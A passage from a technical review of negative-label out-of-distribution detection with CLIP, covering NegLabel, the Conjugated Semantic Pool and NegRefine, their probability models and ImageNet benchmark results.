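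Jiang and colleagues reduce both risks by dividing the negative labels evenly into $G=100$ groups of 100. They compute a separate score for each group, always with all the ID names, and average the results:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{P}{P+N_g},$$

where $N_g$ is the sum over the negative labels in group $g$.

For example, a known image might have a highest cosine similarity of 0.28 with the ID labels. If one negative label reaches 0.31 by chance and the others are negligible, the score without groups is 0.05. With 100 groups, that label lowers the score of only one group, and the average is 0.99. If all 10,000 negative labels have a similarity of 0.20 instead, the score is 0.23 without groups and 0.97 with them, because each group's score includes only 100 negative labels.

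Grouping raises the scores of unknown images too. If the two negative labels in the worked example were in separate groups, image B would score 0.05 in one group and 0.98 in the other, for an average of 0.52. An unknown image therefore gets a very low score only if labels in many groups fit it better than the ID names, even if one label names it exactly. Grouping thus makes the score less sensitive both to accidental matches and to rare correct ones.

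On the ImageNet-1k test, the benefit of grouping outweighs the loss. Grouping lowered average FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%, and every setting from 50 to 1,000 groups gave between 25.4% and 25.8%. The gain depends on averaging many groups. A single randomly chosen group of 100 labels had an FPR95 of 36.6%, and ten groups had 27.5%.

*A Close Look at Negative Label Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) offers theoretical support for the concern about accidental matches. It treats the selected words as a sample that may differ from the real unknown classes, and proves that existing scores of this kind amount to a worst-case estimate over many possible sets of unknown classes. This helps explain why the words don't have to match the real classes, but it also makes the scores too pessimistic and sensitive to a few outlying labels. To correct this, the paper proposes a milder weighting of the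 best-matching labels.

### Computing cost

NegMining runs once for each list of ID names and usually takes a few minutes on one graphics card (an RTX 3090 Ti). Jiang and colleagues' published code includes the WordNet list but no finished list of negative labels, because the selection depends on the user's ID names. A user who adds a class should therefore run NegMining again, a step that MCM and CLIPN do not require.

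At test time, CLIP encodes the image once, as it would for ordinary classification. Comparing the image's vector of 512 numbers with 10,000 stored text vectors takes about 10 million arithmetic operations. Jiang and colleagues measured about a millisecond per image for the detection step. The negative labels don't change which ID class CLIP assigns to an accepted image.

### Results on ImageNet-1k

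Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel on the standard benchmark with CLIP-B/16. They also ran Fort and colleagues' method with the true names of the OOD classes, which shows how much detection could improve with better words. The first five numeric columns give FPR95, and all values are percentages.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
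| MCM | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 | 90.82 |
| CLIPN | 23.94 | 26.17 | 33.45 | 40.83 | 31.10 | 93.10 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| True OOD names, $\tau=0.01$ | 1.47 | 7.11 | 25.32 | 24.88 | 14.69 | 96.88 |

NegLabel did better than MCM on all four sets. Its average was also better than those of eight detectors that Jiang and colleagues applied to a version of CLIP further trained on ImageNet-1k images. The best of those detectors had an average FPR95 of 37.9%.

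NegLabel's average advantage over CLIPN comes almost entirely from iNaturalist. On the other three sets, the average FPR95 is 33.2% for NegLabel and 33.5% for CLIPN, and CLIPN does better on Places and Textures. NegLabel still has the practical advantage of needing no extra training.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between iNaturalist and the other sets to their content. ImageNet-1k has many classes of animals and food, whereas the iNaturalist test set consists of plants, so iNaturalist's class names are the furthest from the ID names. Pictures in SUN and Places often contain several things besides the labeled scene, and some of these may resemble ID classes.

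The selected words fit this explanation. Besides the fern genus, Xu and colleagues give the examples "dwarf golden chinkapin", a shrub, and "genus lepidobotrys", a genus of trees. We can't tell from a few examples how common plant names are in the list, but using only the 200 most distant words lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist to 2.6%, while it stayed above 50% on each of the other sets. NegLabel's best result may therefore depend heavily on pairing an ID set that has few plants with an OOD set that has only plants.

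The explanation does not cover Textures, which has the worst results of the four datasets. Replacing the selected words with the true names lowers FPR95 on Textures from 43.6% to 24.9%, which suggests that some of the errors occur because the selected words describe patterns poorly. Some of the remaining errors probably come from the ID objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in this dataset, and some presumably come from CLIP's own mistakes.

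The good results with true names depended on the temperature. With $\tau=1$, as in Fort and colleagues' original method, the average FPR95 was 64.2% instead of 14.7%.

The prompt template around each label also affects how NegLabel compares with CLIPN. With CLIP's usual template, "A photo of a {label}.", NegLabel's average FPR95 was 36.8%, worse than CLIPN's 31.1%. It fell to 28.3% with the label alone and to 25.4% with "The nice {label}.", the template NegLabel uses, but rose to 54.0% with "A dark photo of a {label}." FPR95 changed most on the Textures dataset, from 72.1% with CLIP's usual template to 43.6% with NegLabel's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long neutral templates make all the texts more alike, so suitable words are harder to select.

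The templates were compared on the same four OOD sets used for the main results. A user with no examples of unknown images could not make that comparison, so the 25.4% is a somewhat optimistic estimate for a new task. Even with the usual template, NegLabel did better than MCM.

Jiang and colleagues also rebuilt ZOC with newer models. They used LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, to name the objects in each picture, and ChatGPT to remove words too similar to the ID names. The average FPR95 was still 85.2%. Like ZOC's original generator, LLaVA tended to describe known breeds with general words such as "dog", which compete with the ID names. NegLabel avoids much of this problem because its negative labels do not come from the test image.

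Later methods that build on NegLabel have reduced the errors further. Xu and colleagues list four such methods with an average FPR95 between 14.0% and 20.9% on the same benchmark, although some of them also learn from the test images as they arrive.

### What the selection and the grouping contribute

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of each step by replacing the 10,000 selected words with 10,000 random ones from WordNet, with and without groups.

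| Negative labels | Groups | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 34.82% | 91.95% |
| Random | 100 | 34.69% | 92.01% |
| Selected by NegMining | 1 | 28.19% | 93.76% |
| Selected by NegMining | 100 | 25.40% | 94.21% |

Using random words as negative labels reduces the error from MCM's 43.9% to 34.7%. Selecting distant words and grouping them reduces it by about as much again. Much of NegLabel's success therefore comes from giving CLIP a large vocabulary to compare the image with. Selection helps on every OOD set, with the largest absolute gain on Textures, where FPR95 falls from 55.9% with random words to 43.6% with selected words, using grouping in both cases.

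Grouping makes no measurable difference with random words. The change of 0.13 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.25 points across repeated random draws. Jiang and colleagues conclude that grouping mainly protects against coincidental matches. This fits the result if random words cause a different kind of error. A random sample of WordNet contains many names of dogs, birds and household objects, so a photograph of a known dog breed will match words in most of the groups, and averaging can't remove the error. NegMining discards most of those words, so the remaining matches are more likely to be isolated, and averaging can dilute them.

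### Other ways to combine the similarities

NegLabel's formula is one of many that reward similarity to the ID names and penalise similarity to the negative labels. Jiang and colleagues compared several of these formulas without grouping the negative labels. Some only count matches, defined as cosine similarities of at least 0.25.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel: sum of ID exponentials, divided by the sum of all exponentials | 28.19% | 93.76% |
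| Largest ID exponential, divided by the sum of all exponentials | 27.48% | 93.46% |
| Highest ID cosine, divided by the sum of all cosines | 30.87% | 92.98% |
| Number of ID matches, divided by the number of all matches | 40.53% | 90.07% |
| Number of ID matches, minus 0.1 times the number of negative matches | 41.43% | 85.33% |
| Minus the number of negative matches | 60.97% | 78.12% |
| Highest ID cosine alone | 61.25% | 86.87% |
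| Sum of ID cosines, minus 0.1 times the sum of negative cosines | 65.51% | 81.27% |
| Sum of ID cosines, divided by the sum of all cosines | 68.26% | 80.21% |

These results support summing over all ID names less strongly than the husky example does. Jiang and colleagues call the sum better overall, but it is better only on AUROC. Using only the best ID name gives a slightly lower FPR95. The sum does better on iNaturalist and SUN, while the best name alone does better on Places and Textures.

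They also conclude from the last row that the exponential is essential. Without it, one good match barely changes the sum of 1,000 ID cosines. If the average ID cosine is 0.15, the sum is about 150, and a correct name with 0.30 raises it by only 0.15. But the score in the third row also has no exponential, and it comes within three points of NegLabel because its numerator uses only the best ID name. It measures how far that name stands out from the average of 11,000 words, much as MCM at $\tau=1$ measures how far it stands out from the average ID name. A good score seems to need some way of emphasising the best matches, and the exponential is one way to do it.

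A score that only counts matches with negative labels, ignoring the ID names, worked very well on iNaturalist (FPR95 of 3.5%) but poorly on Places (89.4%). On Places, the negative labels are therefore useful mainly when the score compares them with the ID names.

With the standard formula, FPR95 stays between 25.2% and 26.9% for temperatures from 0.001 to 0.01, then rises to 39.4% at 0.02. The published results also list a second optimum, of 25.2%, at a temperature of about 0.25. This is probably an error in the listed temperatures. A cosine of 0.3 counts almost 500 million times as much as a cosine of 0.1 at a temperature of 0.01, but only about twice as much at 0.25, so the two temperatures should not give nearly the same result.

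### Known and unknown classes that resemble each other

The four usual OOD sets are mostly unlike ImageNet-1k. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues followed Ming and colleagues in taking both the known and the unknown classes from ImageNet. They used three subsets, with 10, 20 and 100 classes. The smallest, ImageNet-10, has classes like those of CIFAR-10 but larger pictures.

| ID set | OOD set | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 | MCM, AUROC | NegLabel, AUROC |
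|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% | 98.60% | 98.86% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% | 98.09% | 98.81% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.50% | 1.68% | 99.39% | 99.51% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% | 87.20% | 90.19% |

NegLabel improved on MCM in every case, but with 100 known classes it still accepted 40.2% of the unknown images. On the four usual OOD sets, its average FPR95 with the same 100 classes was only 12.8%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the resemblance between the known and unknown classes.

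NegLabel's choice of words contributes to this. If "dog" is a known class, the most useful word for rejecting a wolf is "wolf", but NegMining is designed to leave out words close to the known names. To be rejected, the wolf then has to match some more distant word better than it matches "dog". Distant words are well suited to rejecting a fern or a house.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID, NegLabel does much worse on the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark than on the far-OOD sets. Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.9% and an FPR95 of 23.7% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 75.2% and 69.5% on the near-OOD sets. MCM did worse on the near-OOD sets, with 60.1% and 79.0%, but six detectors in the same comparison that learn from ID images or other extra data had near-OOD AUROCs between 79.0% and 82.6%. At least for SSB-hard, the right words were among NegLabel's candidates, because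 ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so missing words are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. NegMining probably rejected many of the right words because they were too close to the known names.

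## Why negative labels help, and why too many hurt

NegLabel uses about 10,000 of WordNet's 70,000 nouns and adjectives. Jiang and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain why so many labels help. In the model, every added label lowers the error rate. In their experiments, however, the error rate stops falling at about 10,000 labels and then rises. Attempts to explain this rise led to a better choice of labels, the Conjugated Semantic Pool.

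### A model that counts matches

The model replaces NegLabel's score with a cruder one. An image "matches" a negative label if their cosine similarity reaches a fixed threshold, and the detector rejects images with too many matches. Suppose each of $M$ negative labels matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a larger probability $p_2$. If the matches are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution.

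For large $M$, this distribution is close to a normal distribution. An ID image then has $Mp_1$ matches on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must allow up to

$$t=Mp_1+1.645\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$$

matches, because 95% of a normal distribution lies below 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The FPR95 is the probability that an OOD image has no more than $t$ matches. Subtracting the OOD mean from $t$ and dividing by the OOD standard deviation gives

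$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The number of labels appears only in the term with the minus sign, so FPR95 falls towards zero as $M$ grows. The reason is that the difference between the two average counts grows in proportion to $M$, while the random spread of each count grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

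For example, let $p_1=0.01$ and $p_2=0.02$:

| Labels | Matches, ID image | Matches, OOD image | Most matches allowed | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 4.4 | 15.2 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 40 ± 6.3 | 80 ± 8.9 | 50.4 | 0.04% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. With 10,000 labels, the FPR95 would be about one in a billion.

The gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ matters as much as the number of labels. If $p_1$ were 0.015 instead of 0.01, 4,000 labels would give an FPR95 of 20%, worse than 1,000 labels with $p_1$ at 0.01. Under this model, NegMining's preference for distant words makes sense because it should keep $p_1$ low.

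### The measured error rates

Jiang and colleagues tested different numbers of negative labels on ImageNet-1k, first using the words that NegMining ranks as most distant and then using random words from WordNet. All values are FPR95.

| Labels | Random words, average | Selected words, average | Selected, iNaturalist | Selected, Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
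| 200 | 41.0% | 46.2% | 2.6% | 69.0% |
| 1,000 | 35.7% | 36.1% | 1.4% | 56.8% |
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 30.4% | 1.2% | 48.1% |
| 5,000 | 34.7% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 44.3% |
| 10,000 | 34.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| 20,000 | 34.2% | 26.6% | 3.2% | 44.4% |
| 50,000 | 34.0% | 31.7% | 6.9% | 53.0% |

The measured error rates are higher than those in the worked example, as expected, because the example's probabilities are invented. The more serious problem for the model is that the measured rate falls to 25.4% and then rises back to 31.7%. No fixed pair of probabilities with $p_1<p_2$ can produce that curve.

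The best number of negative labels also depends on the unknown images. It was 2,000 for iNaturalist, where using 50,000 made the FPR95 almost six times as high, and 10,000 for the other three sets. A user who doesn't know what the unknown images will look like can't tune this number for them.

Selection only helps with enough labels. With up to 1,000, random words did at least as well as selected ones. Jiang and colleagues explain that the most distant words are far from ID and OOD images alike, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ hardly differ. This explanation is plausible for 200 labels, but the result for 100 looks too extreme for it. AUROC was about 53% on all four sets, and adding another 100 words raised it to 99% on iNaturalist. One possible cause is rounding, since scores get extremely close to 1 when every negative label fits badly.

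### Labels that repeat each other

The assumption of independence fails because many labels match the same thing. A photograph of a fern that matches one fern name will probably match several others, and these extra matches add little new evidence. Images also differ in how many labels they match. A cluttered street scene may match hundreds and a plain product photograph very few, whether or not their classes are known.

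Even weak dependence has a large effect when there are thousands of labels. If the matches of any two labels have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the count grows by a factor of $1+(M-1)\rho$, and $M$ labels are worth only

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of just 0.001, any number of labels is worth at most 1,000 independent labels, and the FPR95 in the example can't fall below 14%. The calculation treats all pairs of labels alike, which real words are not, but it shows why the benefit of more labels runs out.

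Dependence explains a plateau but not a rise, which comes mainly from the order in which NegMining adds words. It starts with the words most distant from the known classes, so each further word is closer to those classes and more likely to match ID images. The average $p_1$ therefore increases with $M$. By 50,000 labels, NegMining has accepted most of the dictionary, and the result is close to that of randomly chosen words.

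Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their discussion, but neither appears in the formula. In an appendix they relax a different assumption, that every label has the same match probability, by giving each label its own. This is more realistic, since "fern" and "tractor" should not match equally many images. The count then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which they prove is still approximately normal for large $M$.

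The extended version still treats the labels as independent, and it does not specify how their probabilities change as NegMining moves down its list. It also cannot explain the plateau, because for a given average match probability, unequal probabilities make the count vary slightly less, which would make detection easier.

Experiments with other vocabularies support the distinction between error that levels off and error that rises as labels are added. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.4 for names of classes similar to each ImageNet class and added them in random order, so later labels were no closer to the known classes than earlier ones. On NINCO, FPR95 kept falling, from 49.9% with five labels per class to 40.6% with 60. On their own harder set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, it levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 labels per class and was 60.9% with all the labels, about 74 per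 class. That increase is small, given that repeated runs with 20 labels had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

### Counting compared with the softmax score

The counting model gives every match equal weight, but NegLabel's softmax score uses a low temperature of 0.01, so one excellent match can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones.

Jiang and colleagues defend the comparison by describing the softmax at this temperature as a "soft binarization", in which only similarities near the highest one count as matches. But the cut-off then varies from image to image, and the highest similarity may belong to an ID name, even though the counting model leaves out ID names.

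Scoring images only by their number of negative matches, as the model does, gave an FPR95 of 61.0%, whereas the model's FPR95 approaches zero as $M$ grows.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, analyse the softmax score itself. Let $P$ be the sum of the exponentials for the ID names, as before, and let $E$ be the average exponential for a label drawn at random from some fixed distribution of negative labels. They prove that, as the number of labels grows, the score approaches

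$$\frac{P}{P+\lambda E},$$

where $\lambda$ is the total weight of the negative labels. More labels thus make the estimate of $E$ more precise, but they do not push the error rate to zero. If $P/E$ ranks some OOD images above ID images, those errors remain however many labels the detector uses. The weight $\lambda$ doesn't change the ranking either.

The theorem concerns labels drawn from the true distribution of negative labels, but the same reasoning applies to random words from WordNet. That reasoning fits the measurements well, since the average FPR95 with random words changed by less than two points between 1,000 and 50,000 labels. For words chosen by NegMining, the distribution shifts as $M$ grows, so the error rate can rise or fall.

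### When a larger pool of words helps

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, kept the counting model but let $p_1$ depend on $r$, the share of the candidate pool that NegMining selects. If the pool contains $C$ words, then $M=rC$. As $r$ grows, $p_1$ rises from its lowest value, $p_0$, at small $r$ to $p_2$ when the detector uses the whole pool. They treat $p_2$ as constant.

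They simplify the formula by accepting 50% of ID images instead of 95%, which removes the term with 1.645. How well the detector separates the two groups then depends mainly on

$$\sqrt{rC}\,\bigl(p_2-p_1(r)\bigr).$$

As the number of labels grows, the first factor increases and the second decreases. If $p_1$ rises linearly, the expression is proportional to $\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)$, which is largest at $r=1/3$. There, an additional label still matches OOD images more often than ID images, but the difference is too small to offset the random variation the label adds. The optimum therefore comes well before the labels become misleading.

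When Chen and colleagues varied the share of the dictionary that NegLabel uses, FPR95 fell and then rose, as predicted. It was lowest, at 25.6%, with a share of 15%, and was 33.9% with the whole dictionary. The best share varies between studies, though, and *NegRefine* found it to be 30% for NegLabel.

Two results do not fit this version of the model either. It predicts chance-level detection with the whole dictionary, because $p_1$ then equals $p_2$, but NegLabel still rejects about two thirds of OOD images in that case, presumably because its score also uses the ID names. And if $p_2$ were constant, the most distant words should always beat the same number of random words, but random words did better with 100 and 200 labels.

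The analysis is more useful as a guide to choosing words. At the best share, detection improves with the size of the pool and with $p_2$, the chance that a label matches an OOD image. A larger dictionary makes the pool bigger, but many of its words don't help. CLIP may not recognise "idealism" or the name of an obscure person in any picture, and such words lower the average $p_2$. Others are near-synonyms, and adding "cellphone" to a pool that already contains "smartphone" brings almost no new information.

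Chen and colleagues tested NegLabel with four English word lists. FPR95 was 43.0% with 17,000 common words, 25.4% with the usual 70,000 from WordNet, 29.2% with 121,000 from a later version of WordNet and 32.1% with a general list of 319,000. They always selected 15% of the words as negative labels, so the two larger lists also gave more labels, and this test can't separate the effect of a list's size from that of its quality. But Jiang and colleagues had drawn 70,000 words from the same general list and got 30.6%. That is about five points worse than WordNet at equal size, so most of the difference between the two lists seems to come from which words they contain.

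### Labels made from adjectives and broad nouns

Chen and colleagues concluded that making up new labels is better than looking for more words. The detector only needs to decide whether an image is ID or OOD, so a negative label does not have to name a class. Their Conjugated Semantic Pool (CSP) consists of phrases such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place".

Each phrase combines a random adjective from WordNet with a random choice from 14 broad nouns, or superclasses: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. CSP adds these phrases to the ordinary nouns. Selection, scoring and grouping work as in NegLabel, but CSP averages the text vectors from several prompt templates instead of using one.

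A noun such as "peacock" matches images of one class with varying properties, while a phrase such as "white creature" matches images of many classes that share a property. The phrase can therefore catch a white peacock even if "peacock" is missing from the selected labels, or a polar bear that CLIP does not place close enough to "polar bear". If the ID classes include many animals, NegMining may leave the phrase out.

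On the ImageNet-1k test, CSP lowered FPR95 on every OOD set. The CSP values are averages over ten runs with different random combinations, and the average FPR95 had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points across runs.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 13.66% | 29.32% | 25.52% | 17.51% | 95.76% |

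Improvements with other image encoders were similar to the 7.9 points. FPR95 fell from 30.7% to 23.1% with ResNet-50, the smallest CLIP model in the comparison, and from 24.8% to 18.2% with the larger ViT-L/14.

### Where the improvement comes from

To separate the effect of the new labels from that of the extra templates, Chen and colleagues compared several pools using averaged templates throughout.

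| Candidate labels | FPR95, Textures | FPR95, average |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 57.6% | 27.4% |
| Nouns and single adjectives | 47.4% | 24.4% |
| Nouns and CSP phrases | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| CSP phrases alone | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The second row is essentially NegLabel with more templates, so the templates account for only about one of the 7.9 points, and attaching the adjectives to broad nouns accounts for the rest. But on iNaturalist, adding the phrases to the nouns raised FPR95 slightly, from 1.40% to 1.54%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the plant photographs, which are similar to one another and which few of the new phrases describe.

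Much of the improvement depends on the single word "pattern". Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 15 random subsets of the superclasses and concluded that any choice helps substantially. FPR95 on Textures was between 20.6% and 24.1% in the six runs that included "pattern", and between 40.7% and 45.7% in the nine runs without it. Textures is a collection of patterns, so "pattern" comes close to naming the unknown classes.

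Without "pattern", the average FPR95 over the four sets was between 21.1% and 22.1%, so CSP lost more than half of its advantage over nouns and single adjectives, which had 24.4%. "Landscape", "place" and "scene" likewise describe what SUN and Places contain. Chen and colleagues reply that users can often guess the broad kinds of unknown input from the setting in which they use the detector. That is reasonable, but a user who guesses badly should expect a smaller improvement than the benchmark suggests.

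Chen and colleagues also checked whether the phrases behave as their analysis requires. On OOD images, the average softmax share of a CSP phrase was 2.6 times that of an ordinary label. The ratio was 11 on Textures but less than a quarter on iNaturalist, which matches the pattern of gains. These figures support the claim that $p_2$ rises, but they do not show what happens to $p_1$. Broad phrases can fit ID images too. For example, a photograph of a doormat, an ID class, matched "cursive view" and "frosty view".

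The evidence that the new labels are independent of the old ones is weaker. Only 3.9% of the ordinary labels were closer to one of the phrases than to any other ordinary label. This rules out large numbers of synonyms between the two groups, but the comparison uses only text and does not measure whether the labels match the same images.

CSP's advantage is less certain when the known and unknown classes are similar. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 42.4% for CSP and 49.4% for NegLabel. But Jiang and colleagues had reported 40.2% for NegLabel on the same sets, which would make CSP slightly worse. On ImageNet-O, 2,000 images chosen because a standard classifier confidently mistook them for ImageNet-1k classes, CSP lowered FPR95 from 56.7% to 51.5%. A broad phrase such as "white creature" can roughly describe an image when the right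 word is missing, but it does little to separate an unknown animal from a known one that looks similar.

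## Negative labels that match known classes, and how to remove them

NegMining is meant to select words unlike the known classes, but some of the words it selects describe those classes well. Peng and colleagues call this the false negative problem. A false negative label resembles an ID class, but the detector counts it as evidence against ID. Such labels lower the scores of ID images, so the user has to lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of them, which lets more OOD images through. Removing false negative labels can therefore reduce FPR95 even if the scores of OOD images stay the same.

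### Why distant words can match known images

One cause is the percentile rule. Because it ignores the closest ID names, it can keep "African daisy" although "daisy" is a known class.

The other cause is that NegMining compares texts with texts, while the detector compares texts with images. An image typically has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its own class name, or an angle of 73 degrees. A word at right angles to the class name could therefore, geometrically, have a cosine as high as 0.95 with the image. To guarantee that a word never fits the image better than the class name does, the cosine between the two texts would have to be −0.82 or lower, making them near opposites. Real words are far from this worst case, but the selection rule does not exclude exceptions such as the fern genus that Xu and colleagues found matching a triceratops.

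In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong looked at ImageNet photographs that CSP, the version of NegLabel with adjective phrases, wrongly rejected. Four of them show different ways in which a negative label can win:

| Class of the image | Cosine with the class name | Best negative label | Cosine with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.319 | blue-eyed African daisy | 0.348 |
| Beach | 0.275 | Costa Rica | 0.315 |
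| Bee | 0.302 | tickseed sunflower | 0.319 |
| Necklace | 0.289 | pinnate-leaved item | 0.291 |

The daisy matched a subcategory of its own class. Ansari and colleagues observe that CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones. CLIP's training may explain this, because a caption that names the exact flower separates its image from the rest of the batch better than "flower" would. The low temperature magnifies the difference, so that at $\tau=0.01$, "blue-eyed African daisy" counts 18 times as much as "daisy". Broad classes such as "daisy", "mushroom" and "stove" are most prone to this error because a dictionary contains names for many kinds of each.

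The beach photograph matched a proper noun, "Costa Rica". It was not taken there, but CLIP's training data probably contained many beach pictures with that name in the caption. "Tobago" also scored higher than "beach", at 0.306. WordNet contains thousands of names of people, places and organisations. NegMining selects many of them because they are usually far from the names of animals and objects.

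The labels for the other two images are correct descriptions, since the bee was sitting on a flower and the necklace was shaped like a leaf. Deleting "tickseed sunflower" would be a mistake, because the detector needs it to reject photographs that show only the flower.

One bad label is seldom enough to get an image rejected, because CSP averages its score over 100 groups of labels and a single label can lower the average by at most 0.01. In one of the comparisons in *NegRefine*, the threshold was 0.91, so the daisy photograph must have matched many labels besides the two African daisies, presumably names of other flowers. If so, a filter that deletes only subcategories of "daisy" would leave those other names in place.

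### Filtering the labels with a language model

*NegRefine* starts with CSP's list of about 8,500 negative labels and filters it in two steps. It first uses a language model to identify proper nouns, such as the names of entities, and deletes them. For each remaining label, it uses CLIP's text encoder to find the ten closest ID names, then prompts the language model to check, for each name, whether the label is a subcategory of it. It deletes the label if any of the ten answers is yes.

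The language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, together about a quarter of the list. Besides African daisies, the subcategories included "morchella" (a mushroom) and "tandoor" (a stove).

Deleting proper nouns lowered FPR95 on all four OOD sets in tests by Ansari and colleagues. They argue that the deletion does not weaken the detector, because a general word such as "island" can still match an unknown image that "Tobago" would have matched. This argument is only partly convincing, because "island" will usually match less strongly if CLIP favours specific names, and NegMining may not have selected "island" at all.

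Consulting WordNet's own hierarchy of categories would take less computation than querying a language model, but Ansari and colleagues rejected the hierarchy because it is inconsistent. It lists "African daisy" beside "daisy" rather than under it, and it splits the kinds of mushroom between two branches.

Their example also shows that the filter affects what counts as known. If a user wants "daisy" to mean only the common daisy, an African daisy is OOD, and the negative label "African daisy" would lead the detector to reject it. Once the filter removes that label, the detector is more likely to accept it. The language model filters labels according to ordinary usage, which may differ from what the user intends.

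### Scoring images that match both kinds of label

For images like the bee on a flower, NegRefine keeps the negative label and changes the score. CLIP learned from captions, which often mention several things, so Ansari and colleagues combine an ID name and a negative label into one text. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" has a cosine of 0.344 with the photograph, compared with 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower" alone, which suggests that the picture contains a bee. For the necklace, adding the class name raises the cosine from 0.291 to 0.340.

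The procedure takes the five best-matching ID names and the five best-matching negative labels for each image and forms all 25 pairs. If $t_{ij}$ is the vector of the text that joins ID name $i$ and negative label $j$, the pair score is

$$S_{\mathrm{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{\exp(\cos(h,t_{ij})/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(h,t_{ij})/\tau)+\exp(\cos(h,\tilde e_j)/\tau)}.$$

It is 0.5 if adding the ID name makes no difference and approaches 1 as the improvement grows. The bee pair gives 0.92 and the necklace pair 0.99. The final score is

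$$S(x)=S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}(x)+2\,S_{\mathrm{MM}}(x).$$

In the published examples, the threshold for this sum is 2.85 out of a possible 3. Since the NegLabel score is at most 1, an image needs a pair score of at least 0.925 to be accepted, which means the ID name must raise the cosine by about 0.025 or more in at least one pair. This test applies to every image, including those that match only one kind of label. An image from NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set, failed with an increase of 0.016, while two ID images passed with 0.048 and 0.062.

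How the pair score is computed strongly affects the result. Using the average of the 25 pairs instead of the best one raises the average FPR95 from 30.1% to 38.9%. Using only the pair of the best ID name and the best negative label gives 36.9%, which is worse than leaving the pair score out. The result hardly changes when three or more of each are used.

An alternative is to compare the labels with each of the 196 patches CLIP divides an image into, so that the bee and the flower can match in different places. Ansari and colleagues tested this with the same filtered list, and their pair score had a higher AUROC than the patch comparison at every weighting they tried. Comparing patches cannot help with the necklace, because both labels describe the same object.

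### How much NegRefine improves detection

Ansari and colleagues chose OOD sets that contain few ID objects. Of the usual four sets, they kept only iNaturalist. They dropped Places and Textures because Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found many ID objects in them, and SUN because they themselves found ID objects in 26.2% of the SUN images they checked. They added NINCO, OpenImage-O (17,632 manually checked images), and "Clean", the 2,715 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had confirmed as OOD in samples from 12 common datasets.

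With ImageNet-1k as ID and CLIP ViT-B/16, the FPR95 values were:

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPN | 19.1% | 30.4% | 41.6% | 66.5% | 39.4% | 88.6% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 68.7% | 35.1% | 89.3% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 68.7% | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 30.1% | 91.8% |

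NegRefine's average is 5.0 points lower than NegLabel's and 4.4 points lower than CSP's. Its improvement on the last three sets is far larger than the variation between ten runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. CSP's advantage over NegLabel is 0.6 points here, compared with almost eight on the usual four sets. This supports the suspicion that much of the larger advantage came from Textures and the word "pattern".

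The filter and the pair score contribute about equally, but their benefits overlap:

| Version | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| CSP | 34.5% |
| With both filters | 31.9% |
| With the pair score | 31.7% |
| With the pair score and the proper-noun filter | 31.1% |
| With the pair score and the subcategory filter | 30.8% |
| With the pair score and both filters | 30.1% |

Deleting 307 subcategories helped slightly more than deleting 1,749 proper nouns. Deleting subcategories was about eight times as effective per label, which fits the idea that one subcategory can damage the scores of a whole class.

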